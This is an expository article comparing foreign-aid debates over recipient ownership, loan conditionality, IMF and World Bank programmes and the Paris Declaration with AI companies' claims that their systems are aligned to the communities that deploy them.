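# What aid ownership debates reveal about claims that AI is aligned to deploying communities

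## What ownership and alignment mean in aid and in AI

Foreign aid is money, goods and expertise governments and international bodies provide to other countries, as gifts or as loans on easy terms. In aid policy, ownership means the control a recipient country has over its own policies while receiving aid. Donors have promised to respect ownership since the 1990s, and evaluators have spent much of that time comparing those promises with results.

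Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use language similar to that of aid agencies. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, describes its programme for governments, OpenAI for Countries, as "aligned with local needs, institutions, and priorities". When Malta joined the programme, OpenAI described the partnership as "tailored to Malta's needs and national AI priorities". But "ownership" and "alignment" each have more than one meaning, so a promise can be true in one sense and false in another.

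### Who gives, who receives and who should benefit

Most figures on aid come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose Development Assistance Committee is made up of the main donor governments. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts their aid at $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of their combined national income. Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and France gave 60.8% of it. The total fell by 23.1% from 2024, the steepest annual drop on record, and American cuts accounted for three-quarters of the fall.

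Of the 2025 total, $126.4 billion was bilateral aid, which a donor government directs itself. The other $47.9 billion went to multilateral bodies such as the World Bank and the United Nations agencies. Donors spent $23.0 billion of their aid on refugees inside their own borders.

A ministry in the receiving country usually signs the aid agreement, though donors also pay charities and contractors. Patients, pupils and farmers are meant to benefit but seldom take part in the talks. The money comes from taxpayers in another country who will never see the clinic or the school. In a shop, the customer who pays can also complain and go elsewhere, but in aid those roles fall to different people.

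Buiter (2004), in *Country Ownership*, listed three needs that lead governments to accept donors' terms: money that markets will not lend them, expertise they cannot afford, and an outside commitment that makes up for weak political institutions at home.

### Ownership as commitment, ownership as control

Almost everyone in aid supports ownership. Fraser and Whitfield (2008), in *The Politics of Aid*, argued that this agreement is partly an illusion, because people use the word to mean two different things. Their evidence came from eight African countries, mostly from interviews with politicians and civil servants.

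Ownership as control is the recipient's power over the outcome of its negotiations with donors, that is, over which policies the government adopts and which it carries out. People who use the word this way tend to think recipients have too little control, and they blame conditionality, the practice of making aid depend on the recipient doing what the donor specifies. They want donors to drop the conditions, and recipient governments to set their own priorities and turn down aid that does not fit them.

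Ownership as commitment means that the recipient believes in an agreed programme and works energetically to carry it out. From the 1980s, that programme was typically a set of free-market reforms that donors favoured. A 1998 World Bank study, quoted in the book chapter *Fostering ownership*, equated ownership with "strong domestic support of reforms" and named a lack of this support as a key reason why loans had failed to bring about the reforms.

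A government that pushes a lender's programme through despite protest at home shows strong commitment, but an observer still can't tell who chose the programme. Fraser and Whitfield thought "ownership" stayed vague because a loose term "helps lubricate international negotiations" by letting every party sign up to more ownership. They also found that donors often let recipients run more of the aid process only after the recipients had shown commitment to the donors' preferences.

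In their research they kept only the control meaning, and measured it with a method adapted from earlier work. The method sorts the policies a government implemented into three groups: policies it would have chosen regardless of donors, compromises, and policies it accepted reluctantly to get the aid. The larger the first group, the greater the government's control. The sorting is difficult in practice. Donor staff and local officials now spend years in joint planning exercises, so a ministry's first draft may already reflect guesses about what donors will fund, and the main evidence is what negotiators remember. Even so, they found that Botswana had kept the most control, Ethiopia and Rwanda had kept a good deal, and the other five countries had done little to challenge their donors' dominance. One of those five was Tanzania, which people in aid often cited as a model of ownership.

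The method can identify who has control only where a government and its donors want different things. If they agree on everything, an observer cannot tell whether the government is leading or following.

### Who in the country owns anything

Buiter, then chief economist of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, thought the problem was the word "country". He first listed four things lenders might mean when they call a programme country-owned: the country designed it, agrees with its aims, believes the programme will achieve them, or carries it out. Each has weaker versions. In the weakest version of country design, officials learn of the programme after the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have drawn it up.

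Buiter then asked who "the country" was in any of those sentences. A population has conflicting interests, and many of the governments that borrow from international lenders do not represent their people. He asked whether country ownership in Uzbekistan would mean that President Karimov had agreed. Lenders had begun to ask for poverty plans that governments had discussed with charities, religious bodies and lobby groups, but Buiter could not see how anyone could turn such a range of views into one national position. He also noticed that private business was largely missing from the meetings. He concluded that "country-owned" tended in practice to mean "supported by the people who own the country".

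His paper also distinguishes the people whose cooperation a programme needs from the people it affects. A lender can win over every official the programme depends on while the majority, who had no say in it, lose out.

Some evidence supports his view. *Thematic Study on the Paris Declaration, Aid Effectiveness and Development Effectiveness* (Stern, Altinger and colleagues, 2008) reviewed case studies and found that country ownership often had a narrow base. Aid reforms in the preceding years seemed to have strengthened governments' ownership more than that of parliaments, civil society or business.

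Buiter's remedy is harder to accept. He wanted lenders who took ownership seriously to deal only with governments that met international benchmarks on matters such as press freedom, independent courts and the right to strike, and he admitted that this would mean far fewer programmes. It would also let outsiders decide who may speak for a country. Fraser and Whitfield worried about this kind of judgement, because they thought scholars had been too ready to assume that African governments resisted donors for bad reasons. They defended a government's control over policy whatever its aims, arguing that people cannot win a say over policies that foreigners set. They thought freedom from outside control was necessary for popular control but not sufficient.

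Both positions can be right about the same country if its government controls policy and its citizens have no say in it. Aid officials have not settled the matter either. The OECD's *The Deeper Struggle Over Country Ownership* (2015) describes arguments at international meetings in Accra and Busan over whether to speak of "governmental", "country" or "democratic" ownership. The arguments over wording reflected a dispute about whether donors' true partners are governments or whole societies.

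### Two kinds of alignment

Aid alignment means that donors follow the recipient's priorities and work through its country systems (the government's own budget, accounting, procurement and monitoring procedures). The standard statement is the Paris Declaration (OECD, 2005). A donor can follow the recipient's priorities without using its systems, for example by paying for the clinics that a national plan calls for but hiring its own contractors and insisting on its own reports.

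AI alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that some person or group intends. In the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the relevant intentions and values may be those of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole. Much day-to-day research uses a narrower definition, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Scientists know too little about what goals current systems have, if any, to test for more than behaviour. A fuller definition in the same document refers to the intentions of the system's "creators or operators", which leaves out a patient whose nurse consults the system. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), researchers in the field hardly address whose values a system should follow.

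*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) explains why better engineering would not answer that question. It draws on the economic concept of a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. Delegation to an AI system can fail because the system's formal objective does not capture what the principal wanted, because the principal cannot see or check what the system does, or because several principals want different things. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others. A system can perform almost perfectly and be fully open to inspection, yet still benefit one group while harming another.

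Developers also train values of their own into their models. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) works out the effect in a mathematical model. Write V for a user's values and C for the developer's fixed set. The system settles at a weighted average of the two,

(1 − w)V + wC,

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the developer's values. It follows that two communities with values V₁ and V₂, and the same w, get systems that differ by only (1 − w)(V₁ − V₂). At w = 0.4, two-fifths of the difference between them has gone. These are equations and not measurements of any product. They do make clear how a model can adapt to every community it meets and still pull all of them towards one point.

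Aid alignment has the same kind of gap. A donor that follows a national strategy exactly is following whoever wrote it, and Stern and colleagues found that donors still strongly influenced the government's priorities in many countries.

The word "alignment" also refers to an organisation's conduct in aid but to a system's behaviour in AI. OpenAI's phrase about local needs and institutions describes an initiative, so it is closer to the aid sense. A government could accept it in full and still not know how the model will answer a question about, say, abortion or a disputed border.

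### Three claims inside one

A developer who says "our AI serves local goals" may be claiming that the system does what local users ask, that local people chose its purpose, or that local people can change or end it. Promotional language tends not to distinguish these claims. OpenAI has offered governments AI "of, by, and for the needs of each particular country", in coordination with the US government. Any useful product could be "for" a country's needs, but "by" suggests that somebody in the country made the decisions.

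In a hypothetical case, a developer and a foreign charity supply an AI assistant to clinics in a rural district. Nurses describe a patient's symptoms in their own language, and the assistant drafts a referral letter. It does this well, and the nurses like it. But the developer and the charity chose referral letters before anyone from the district joined the talks, and the nurses would have preferred help with recurring medicine shortages. The developer decides which symptoms count as urgent, and under the contract only the charity can cancel the service. The assistant does what local users ask, but local people did not choose its purpose and cannot change the assistant or end the service.

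The district may still be better off with the assistant, just as nurses benefit from thermometers they did not design. A developer who claims only that the assistant is useful needs only evidence of its usefulness, but usage figures are not enough to support the claim that it serves local goals. Keen use of the assistant is close to ownership as commitment, while ownership as control would require a say over its purpose and the power to alter it or switch it off.

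Choosing the purpose is a form of agenda-setting, which means deciding which problems to address and which options to consider before anyone can be consulted. Including people in later meetings does not give them a part in those decisions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research on AI in the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) in which people had formal places in governance initiatives but no part in allocating resources or setting priorities. It also cites Masakhane, an African-led research community, as proof that locally controlled work can succeed, so this exclusion is not inevitable.

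Buiter's question applies here too, with "local" in place of "country". The nurse, the health minister and the patient are all local, and a system may suit one but not the others.

### Matching the parties in aid to the parties in AI

In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) applied lessons from development work to AI. They traced failures of development projects to paternalism and excessive faith in technology, among other causes, and wanted the "self-ownership" of communities to drive the design of AI systems. A closer comparison requires an AI counterpart for each party in aid.

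| In aid | In AI | In the clinic example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donor | Developer: the company that trains the model and sets its rules | The company behind the assistant |
| Recipient government | Deployer: the ministry, clinic, school or company that puts the system to use | The clinics |
| Citizen | Deploying community: the people among whom the system operates, including those who never chose it | Patients and their families, and the nurses |

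The match between aid and AI is rough. The charity in the example is on the donor's side but isn't a developer, and real arrangements look like that too. In May 2026 the developer Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership of grants, credits for using AI models and technical support for programmes in low- and middle-income countries. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) suggests that such philanthropy may add a new layer of dependency. Deployers also differ from governments, since a private clinic can use a system without claiming to represent anybody.

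Four differences between aid and AI could invalidate the comparison. One is that AI deployers often pay for the service. A ministry that buys a service can decline to renew it, a kind of pressure that the recipient of a gift lacks. Both the company and the participating governments fund OpenAI for Countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure*.

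Software is also easier to alter than a clinic or a road. A developer that hosts its own model can change it remotely, overnight, for every user at once. The change could fix a fault that a ministry had reported, or remove a feature that its staff relied on. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* notes that the consumer AI systems that researchers have documented in Latin America and the Caribbean overwhelmingly run on servers abroad and receive their updates from there. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download the learned numbers that make up such a model, and the developer cannot change a copy that somebody else runs.

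A donor can't spend the same dollar in two countries, but a developer can cheaply supply a second country with a copy of the same model. Countries may therefore have less need to compete for help from developers than from donors. The low cost of copying also lets one company's rules reach a great many countries.

Finally, a dissatisfied deployer may be able to switch to a rival model. One participant in the study *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025) had rejected ChatGPT because it was not open source. But nine participants reported considerable dependence on outside AI companies, and their worries included lock-in, where leaving a supplier costs too much. High prices also pushed organisations towards cheaper consumer tools with weak governance. Governments can also buy "sovereign AI", products and infrastructure that vendors present as a route to national independence.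 *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) relays a warning that these offers can disguise continued reliance on American firms.

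## World Bank and IMF policy loans: reform as a condition, then ownership as a condition

A government that runs out of foreign currency has few lenders to choose from. From 1980 on, many governments in that position borrowed from the World Bank, which lends for development, and from the IMF, which lends to countries that cannot cover their foreign payments. Both asked for policy changes in return. Two decades later, they also asked poor borrowers to show that the policies were their own.

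### How an adjustment loan worked

The World Bank introduced structural adjustment loans in 1980. Unlike a loan for a specific project such as a dam, a structural adjustment loan gave the government foreign currency for general use. In exchange, the government promised reforms such as lower trade barriers, the sale of state companies or an end to fixed crop prices. In *Consensus Building, Knowledge, and Conditionality*, Collier (2001), then head of the Bank's development research group, described policy change as what governments gave in return for aid.

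The government and the lender first negotiated a list of reforms. The government often had to carry out some of them, called "prior actions", before the lender's board voted on the loan. After the vote, the lender paid a first instalment and held back the rest. Before each later instalment, its staff checked whether the government had met the conditions due by then. If the government had missed one, the lender could delay the money, cancel it, or grant a waiver, which is formal permission to pay anyway.

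Donors still attach conditions to money, as the United States does in its recent health agreements, and the IMF was still using the older procedure in Sri Lanka in 2026. The IMF announced that the government had completed its prior actions, which were to restore fuel and electricity prices to levels that cover costs. The government had also met every numerical target for the end of 2025, but it had broken two standing conditions, one against falling behind on foreign payments and one against new import restrictions. The IMF's staff report, *Sri Lanka* (2026), includes a request for a waiver. The board completed the review and released about $695 million.

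Waivers can be sensible. A cyclone and a war in the Middle East had hit Sri Lanka during the programme, and no negotiator could have written conditions to fit both. In a 2005 review of its conditions, the IMF described waivers as a way to give governments flexibility after the fact, especially over timing. But a government that expects a waiver has less reason to meet the condition.

### One reform, sold five times

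Kenya was the first country in sub-Saharan Africa to receive a structural adjustment loan from the World Bank. By Collier's count, its government promised the same agricultural reform in return for World Bank money five times in 15 years. In Malawi, he found the same condition in seven of eight policy papers the Bank prepared.

O'Brien and Ryan (1999), in *Aid and Reform in Africa*, followed Kenya's loans year by year. The World Bank lent $55 million in 1980 and $130.9 million in 1982. One condition of the 1982 loan was a freer market in cereals, which a state board dominated. Bank officials thought progress was poor and held back the second instalment, $50 million, for nine months. They paid it in early 1984, although the government had still not fully met the conditions, especially those on cereals. New agricultural loans followed in 1986 and 1991. Swamy, who reviewed Kenya's programme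 for the Bank, found that it released instalments when Kenya had met conditions "in letter but not in spirit".

Kenya's lenders did sometimes stop paying. In 1980 the IMF approved a credit of 241.5 million special drawing rights (the IMF's unit of account), but Kenya had drawn only 90 million when the arrangement ended early, in January 1982. A smaller credit approved later that year also ended early, again with 90 million drawn. The IMF then approved another in 1983. O'Brien and Ryan called the relationship "stop-go". Each interruption hurt, but the government could expect a new agreement soon afterwards.

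The most severe suspension came in November 1991, when donors froze aid to Kenya. Aid had recently equalled 14% of the country's national income and about 45% of the government budget. Economic reform had weakened by then, but the Cold War had also ended, so Western governments no longer needed Kenya's loyalty, and they had added democracy and good governance to their demands. These political changes had little to do with cereals, but they made the threat to withhold money more believable.

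### Why the threat to withhold money was weak

A little arithmetic explains Kenya's behaviour. Let *A* be the aid at stake and *c* the cost of the reform to the people in power, such as lost votes or jobs they can no longer hand to supporters. Let *p* be the chance that the lender withholds the money if the government does not reform. A government that dislikes the reform will carry it out only if

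*p* × *A* > *c*.

With aid of 100 and a cost of 20, *p* must exceed 20%. If *p* is only 10%, a government that breaks its promise can expect 90, while one that keeps it is left with 80. The government that broke its promise can also offer the same reform again next time.

The aid at stake is usually smaller than the loan. If the lender has already paid 60 of the 100, only 40 remains. The chance of losing it must then exceed 50% to make the same reform worthwhile. If the lender merely delays the money, the government loses only the cost of waiting. At an interest rate of, say, 10% a year, nine months without $50 million would have cost Kenya about $3.75 million.

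For a government that wants the reform anyway, *c* is zero or negative, and it will go ahead whatever the lender threatens.

Lenders kept paying partly because of pressure inside the agencies to spend. Edgren, a former chief economist of Sweden's aid agency, wrote in 1996 that boards and parliaments notice unspent money and may cut the next year's allocation. He added that most of the people responsible have moved to other jobs by the time evaluators judge the results. Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done About It?*, traced part of the problem to committing a sum to each country in advance, which leaves an official who refuses to pay with nowhere better to send the money. He proposed committing one sum to a group of countries and dividing it according to their relative performance, so that money refused to one government would go to another.

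Concern for the poor also weakens the threat to stop paying. A lender that stops paying during a crisis hurts patients and pupils who broke no promise, and the government knows that the lender does not want to hurt them. Economists call this the Samaritan's dilemma. Voters cannot easily correct the problem either, because the people who see the results cannot punish the officials who chose to pay. *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (Svensson, 2006) pointed out that the separation of taxpayers from beneficiaries blocks the usual feedback on performance.

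Collier added that lenders want governments to repay their old loans, and cutting off new money makes that less likely. He cited work by Svensson which found that payments depended more on a country's debts than on whether it had met its conditions. Another study he cited found that the IMF was more likely to approve loans to countries that voted with the United States at the United Nations, though Collier warned that the votes might not be the cause. Boston University's *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, a brief written for the IMF's 2026 review, similarly reports that countries aligned with the Fund's Western shareholders are more likely to get loans with lighter conditions.

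Aid can even delay reform by easing the crisis that was forcing a government to act. For this point, Collier drew on a study of ten reform programmes, in which none of the sustained reforms began with an offer of aid and governments started them themselves, often in response to a crisis.

The comparison with AI fails in one respect. A ministry can sign a loan condition, ignore it and still receive the money, but it cannot ignore a fixed rule that a developer has trained into a model.

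### Politics at home predicted success

Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, tested whether more effort by lenders made programmes more likely to succeed. They began with 272 World Bank adjustment loans that ended between 1980 and 1995. The Bank's evaluation department, which reports to the board rather than management, had rated each programme a success or a failure. Its evaluators asked whether real reform had happened, since a government could meet many minor conditions without changing much.

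Dollar and Svensson could assemble nearly complete data for 182 of the loans. Of these, 117 had succeeded and 65, or 36%, had failed.

| Average for each group | Successful loans | Failed loans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of borrowers with an elected government | 50.4% | 32.3% |
| Government crises during the reform | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Number of conditions | 45 | 44 |
| Size of loan | $160 million | $153 million |
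| Staff weeks spent on preparation | 141 | 128 |
| Staff weeks spent on supervision | 69 | 101 |

The borrowers differed much more than the loans did. Dollar and Svensson then built a statistical model using whether each country's government was elected, how long it had been in power, how many political crises it went through, and how ethnically divided the population was. Across 220 programmes in 67 countries, these four facts alone predicted success or failure correctly 75% of the time. With other things equal, a newly elected government had about a 95% chance of success, while an authoritarian leader 13 years into power had about a 65% chance. The 75% is less impressive than it looks, because always guessing "success" would have been right for 64% of the smaller sample.

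Failed loans received almost 50% more supervision than successful ones. Supervision might have done harm, but more likely Bank staff rushed to rescue loans already in trouble. To separate the two explanations, Dollar and Svensson predicted staff time from facts that influence it but should not affect the reform, such as a country's population and region. They found no relationship between predicted staff time and success, for either preparation or supervision. They had already dropped the number of conditions and the size of the loan from this part of the analysis because neither showed any relationship with the outcome.

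They concluded that donors should look for reformers and stop trying to create them. Their example was Zambia, where in the 1980s the Bank approved four adjustment loans, worth $212 million, for a long-serving government that had not been democratically elected. The Bank cancelled less than 2% of the money, and its evaluators later rated three of the four programmes as failures.

The findings have two limitations. Every government in the sample had a loan, so the data cannot show whether lending itself makes reform more likely. Dollar and Svensson acknowledged this, and cited the economist Jeffrey Sachs's view that aid had helped committed reformers keep public support. Their estimates of the effect of staff time are also very imprecise. In the fullest version of the model, the estimate for preparation is 0.32 with a standard error of about 1.35, so although the study found no sign that lenders'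 effort mattered, it could have missed a substantial effect.

Killick, Gunatilaka and Marr, in *Aid and the Political Economy of Policy Change* (1998), examined 21 borrowing countries and found that when lender and government wanted different things, the government's own interests usually decided what happened. Lenders seldom punished governments for not complying. This is what one would expect, since a longer list of conditions does not make reform easier for the government or the threat to withhold money more believable.

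### A national plan as the price of debt relief

By the late 1990s the World Bank and the IMF accepted that reforms tended to last where governments wanted them. So in 1999 they began requiring a Poverty Reduction Strategy Paper from any poor country that wanted new loans on easy terms or debt relief under their programme for heavily indebted countries. This was a national plan against poverty, which the government was to write itself after consulting its citizens. An interim version was enough to qualify for relief, but permanent cancellation of debt normally required a full plan and a year of carrying it out. Staff of the two lenders jointly assessed each plan and sent their assessment to both boards.

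In 2004, the lenders' own evaluators reported improvements, the World Bank's in *The Poverty Reduction Strategy Initiative* and the IMF's in *Evaluation of the IMF's Role in Poverty Reduction Strategy Papers and the Poverty Reduction and Growth Facility*. Lenders' staff had largely written the earlier policy papers, but now ministries drafted the plans, and charities and other groups could give their views. The plans also focused more on who was poor and why, and on health and education spending, which were the kinds of questions that consultation influenced most.

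It had much less influence on the economic framework, meaning the inflation and budget deficit targets and reforms such as privatisation. The IMF's evaluators found that people outside a small official circle rarely got to debate alternatives. The framework limited everything else, because a deficit target largely determines how much a government can spend. Suppose the target allows spending of 100, and salaries and debt payments take 80. Citizens at a consultation can debate whether to spend the remaining 20 on roads or clinics, but not whether the government could have afforded to spend 105. The nurses in the clinic example faced the same kind of agenda-setting.

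The World Bank's evaluators found that the plans added most in countries whose governments already led their donors firmly, and least where donors dominated. Many governments concentrated on finishing the document they needed to get the money. People in the borrowing countries saw the Washington boards' consideration of each plan as outsiders signing off a strategy that was supposed to be the country's own.

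Consultation can also mislead. Collier described an exercise in Uganda in the 1990s in which researchers asked communities about poverty and concluded that the rich were getting richer and the poor poorer. National household surveys showed poverty falling in every year of the survey, and inequality falling too. A later defender of the exercise admitted that some participants were paid, and suggested that better conditions had made people more willing to complain. Collier was not a neutral judge, because he favoured the market reforms that Uganda had adopted. Still, when a government consults widely, people may tell it what they think researchers want to hear, or what they hope to get, as well as what they need.

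### Writing what the lender will approve

Governments also guess what their funders want. The economist Cheru, who reported on the new plans to the United Nations Commission on Human Rights in 2001, described officials who would rather give the IMF what it wanted in advance than sit through its lectures.

It can be rational for a government to submit a plan it likes less. Imagine a ministry that values its preferred plan at 30 and a conventional plan at 10. It thinks the lenders have a 50% chance of approving the first and a 95% chance of approving the second, and approval brings aid of 100. The preferred plan is then worth 30 + 50 = 80 to the ministry and the conventional one 10 + 95 = 105, so it submits the conventional plan. The lenders don't have to reject anything or state a condition, and the government and everyone it consulted sign the plan.

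From outside, this looks the same as agreement, so Fraser and Whitfield's method only works when there are disagreements to examine. A government that has proposed something its lender disliked, and still received the money, has shown some control. Likewise, when a government wants exactly what its AI developer sells, it would help to know whether the government has ever asked for something the company did not want to provide, and what happened to the partnership when it did.

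### When a government wants conditions

Some economists think this picture is too hostile to conditions. In *Conditionality and Ownership in IMF Lending* (2002), Drazen argued that conditions would be pointless if everyone in a country agreed with the lender, but that countries are full of disagreement. A finance minister may want a reform that a powerful industry is blocking. A condition strengthens the minister's position, because the country now loses its loan if the industry keeps blocking the reform. The minister can own the reform and still welcome the condition. Dollar and Svensson similarly compared such loans to membership of the World Trade Organization, which helps a government commit itself to its own policies.

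This works only if the threat to withhold the loan is credible. Suppose the reform would cost the industry 20, and losing the loan would cost it 30 through scarcer imports and higher taxes. If the lender is certain to withhold the money, the industry should give in. If the chance is only a half, the expected loss from blocking the reform is 15, so the industry will keep blocking it. Lenders who nearly always pay therefore do little to help the reformers who might have wanted conditions. Their loans also gave private investors only weak evidence that a reform would last, because more than a third of the programmes in Dollar and Svensson's data failed, and the money was usually paid anyway.

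Collier thought conditions had been useful where a government had already begun to reform and had chosen the conditions itself. By committing to two or three vital changes, it could show its own officials which ones mattered, while a long list made this less clear. He also thought that lenders harmed willing governments by pushing for reform in public and claiming the credit when it worked, because investors then saw only the failed policies as the government's own. One African president, annoyed by donors' complaints about political rights, threatened to reverse his country's economic reforms. Collier noted that the threat made sense only if both sides thought the reforms belonged to the donors.

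In 2003, Khan and Sharma, both at the IMF, defended conditions as a safeguard that any lender needs, and wanted borrowers to have a larger part in designing programmes. For them, a government owned a programme if it shared the IMF's objectives and its understanding of the economics. Konstantinidis and Reinsberg (2024), in *Ownership of IMF Conditionality*, object that this gives the Fund's programme design a "dubious sense of infallibility". Under this definition, a government that thinks the IMF has its economics wrong cannot own any programme, even if the government is right.

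Drazen's argument also raises Buiter's question of who the country is. A minister who uses a condition to overcome a monopoly may be serving most citizens. But a minister can also use one to override a parliament that has good reasons to object, or to bind the next government before it is elected. The minister gains control in each case, but whether the public does depends on whose opposition is overcome.

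### Conditions since 2002

If conditions help most when they are few and the government has chosen them, lenders should have shortened their lists. The IMF promised to do so. In 2002 it adopted the guidelines on conditions that it still uses, its third set since 1968. An IMF paper on the new approach proposed to limit structural conditions, which change how an economy is organised, to measures critical for a programme's success, and to encourage national ownership. When a journalist asked the Fund's managing director, Christine Lagarde, about structural adjustment in 2014, she replied, "We do not do that anymore."

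In *IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014*, Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King (2016) checked such statements against the loan documents. They collected the agreements from archives and recorded each condition separately, 55,465 in total according to their summary in Good Authority, a political science site. They found that structural conditions, including those on privatisation and labour market deregulation, had made an "emphatic return", as Stubbs put it in a University of Cambridge announcement.

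Counting conditions is a crude way to measure them. One reform split into five steps counts five times, and a requirement to publish a report counts as much as a requirement to sell a railway. The count also leaves out any policy that a government adopted in advance to please the lender. But counting is a fair way to test a claim that a certain kind of condition no longer exists, and it shows that Lagarde's claim is false.

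The IMF's own evaluators also had doubts. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2018) updated a 2007 study and warned, in a passage quoted in the Bretton Woods Project's *Structural adjustment is dead long live structural adjustment* (2019), that "there are still concerns about lack of country ownership". The number of structural conditions had shown some signs of rising, and the evaluators still questioned their impact. When the IMF reviewed its programmes in 2019, it listed ownership, along with external shocks, among the factors other than programme design that affected results. This treats ownership as something the borrower brings to a programme, although the programme's design may have helped to destroy it.

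The IMF's latest review ended in September 2026. It covered 132 programmes that the board approved between 2018 and 2024, according to *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (IMF, 2025), a set of slides for a meeting with civil society groups. Staff asked the groups whether programmes took proper account of each country's circumstances and how the Fund could "better explain" its conditions to citizens. The second question is about winning support for conditions, not about who should set them. A public consultation in spring 2026 drew 83 responses (IMF, 2026).

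Channel Africa's *IMF moves to make lending programmes more realistic, adaptable* reports that the review found programmes had responded quickly to the pandemic and later shocks, but that repeated shocks and failures to carry out reforms had kept some countries from recovering. The IMF's directors again wanted to avoid excessive conditions and concentrate on measures essential for stability. They also wanted programmes to rest on realistic forecasts and allow for what each government can manage. The Fund will try out a medium-term strategy for prioritising structural reforms and will assess programmes more systematically when they end.

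The directors disagreed about how early governments should cut their deficits. Most supported early cuts where necessary and feasible, provided that programmes took account of vulnerable households. Several warned against making this a general recommendation, especially for poor countries and those in conflict. Nabil Abdo, an adviser at the international charity Oxfam, complained in *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era of structural adjustment"* (2026) that the Fund had dismissed civil society's warnings about large early cuts, even though many board members shared them. He welcomed the board's recognition that programmes must consider who bears the cost, and asked for evidence of this in the programmes themselves.

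## The Paris Declaration: what happened when donors promised to align

The World Bank and the IMF had asked poor governments to prove that they owned their plans. In 2005, more than 100 donors and developing countries endorsed the Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness, in which donors promised in turn to follow recipients' priorities and work through their institutions. Both sides agreed to measure their progress, and monitoring continues in another form today, so there are about twenty years of evidence on what donors did after promising to align.

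### What the two sides promised

The declaration contains 56 commitments under five principles. The first two are ownership and alignment. The third, harmonisation, means that donors co-ordinate with one another so that a ministry does not have to satisfy each of them separately. The last two are managing for results, which means judging aid by what it achieves, and mutual accountability, which means that donors and governments answer to each other for their promises.

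The Paris Declaration had 12 numbered indicators, most with a target for 2010, and surveys in 2006, 2008 and 2011 tracked them. But it was a political agreement without penalties, so a donor that broke a commitment risked only a poor score, while a government that broke a loan condition risked losing money.

The 2008 survey showed that progress was too slow, and donors and recipients made further promises at a meeting in Accra that year. Donors agreed to treat country systems as "the first option" for aid to government-run activities, and to aim to send at least half of their government-to-government aid through them. Donors and recipients agreed to keep conditions few and to draw them from national development strategies. Recipient governments promised to work more closely with parliaments, local authorities and civil society, which extended ownership beyond the ministries. In 2011, at Busan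 in South Korea, donors committed to rely on each government's results framework, the goals and measures it uses to track its own plan, and to avoid separate monitoring systems as far as possible.

Some of these promises were too vague to check. The OECD's *Aid Effectiveness 2005-10* (2011), which presents the results of the last Paris survey, notes that donors had no agreed definition of the aim of sending half their aid through country systems and interpreted it in different ways.

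### A grade for ownership

In the declaration, ownership meant mainly that governments "exercise leadership over their development policies and strategies". Because leadership is hard to measure, the negotiators chose to assess national development strategies instead. The World Bank gave each country a grade from A to E based on whether it had a single authoritative development policy, whether its strategy was realistic and set clear priorities, and whether the government had costed its policies and tied them to the budget. The target was for 75% of countries to earn an A or a B.

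In 2005, five of the 45 graded countries reached that level. By 2010, 28 of 76 had, or 37%. The most common weakness was the link to the budget, on which 72% of countries scored C or lower. This part of the grade is useful because donors have little to align with when a plan has no funding.

But the grade doesn't show who chose the plan. A strategy that officials wrote to please their lenders could earn an A if its priorities were clear and its costs realistic. Rwanda and Tanzania were the first two countries to get an A. Two years before these grades, a study by Fraser and Whitfield had found that Rwanda kept a good deal of control over its policies while Tanzania did little to challenge its donors. Tanzania may have changed in those two years, but a measure of control would probably have scored the two countries differently.

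The World Bank was also grading its own borrowers. In earlier rounds, Bank staff had led a review of documents. For the 2011 survey, governments, donors and civil society groups in each country first discussed a questionnaire, but the Bank still decided the grade.

The measure may also penalise governments that plan in other ways. Poorer countries often wrote comprehensive strategies as a condition of debt relief, but the OECD observed that such strategies are not always the norm in middle-income countries such as Morocco. A government could therefore run its own affairs with little donor interference and still score badly.

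The grade also doesn't settle Buiter's question of who "the country" is. Fourteen governments answered an optional set of questions about who had helped write their strategies. All reported some participation by parliament, local government and groups outside the state. Yet in almost a third of the countries parliament did not discuss the strategy, and none had a permanent, unified way to keep these groups involved. Respondents in some countries called the consultations a formality, and some complained of excessive pressure from donors during them. The sample was small and the countries were describing themselves, so actual participation may well have been lower.

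### One target out of 13

Seventy-eight countries and territories volunteered for the 2011 survey. It covered more than $70 billion of aid, around three-quarters of the core aid that developing countries received. Donors and governments had met one of the 13 targets for which there was enough data.

| Measure | Target for 2010 | Result in 2010 | Countries in the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
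| Aid to government that appears in the national budget | 85% | 41% | 78 |
| Aid to government that uses the country's financial systems | 55% | 48% | 32 |
| Parallel project units | 565 | 1,158 | 32 |
| Donor missions that donors made jointly | 40% | 19% | 78 |
| Technical co-operation that donors co-ordinated | 50% | 57% | 78 |

The panel consists of the 32 countries that took part in both the 2006 and 2011 surveys. The OECD used it for targets that depended on the 2005 starting point. It is also the better guide to change over time, because the countries that joined later included more middle-income countries.

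The one success, in co-ordinating technical co-operation, was modest. Technical co-operation is mostly expert advice and training. It counted as co-ordinated if it matched the government's stated priorities, local authorities controlled it, and donors used shared arrangements where these existed. In the 32-country panel, the co-ordinated share was already 49% in 2005, just below the 50% target. It passed the target by 2007, then fell back to 51% in 2010.

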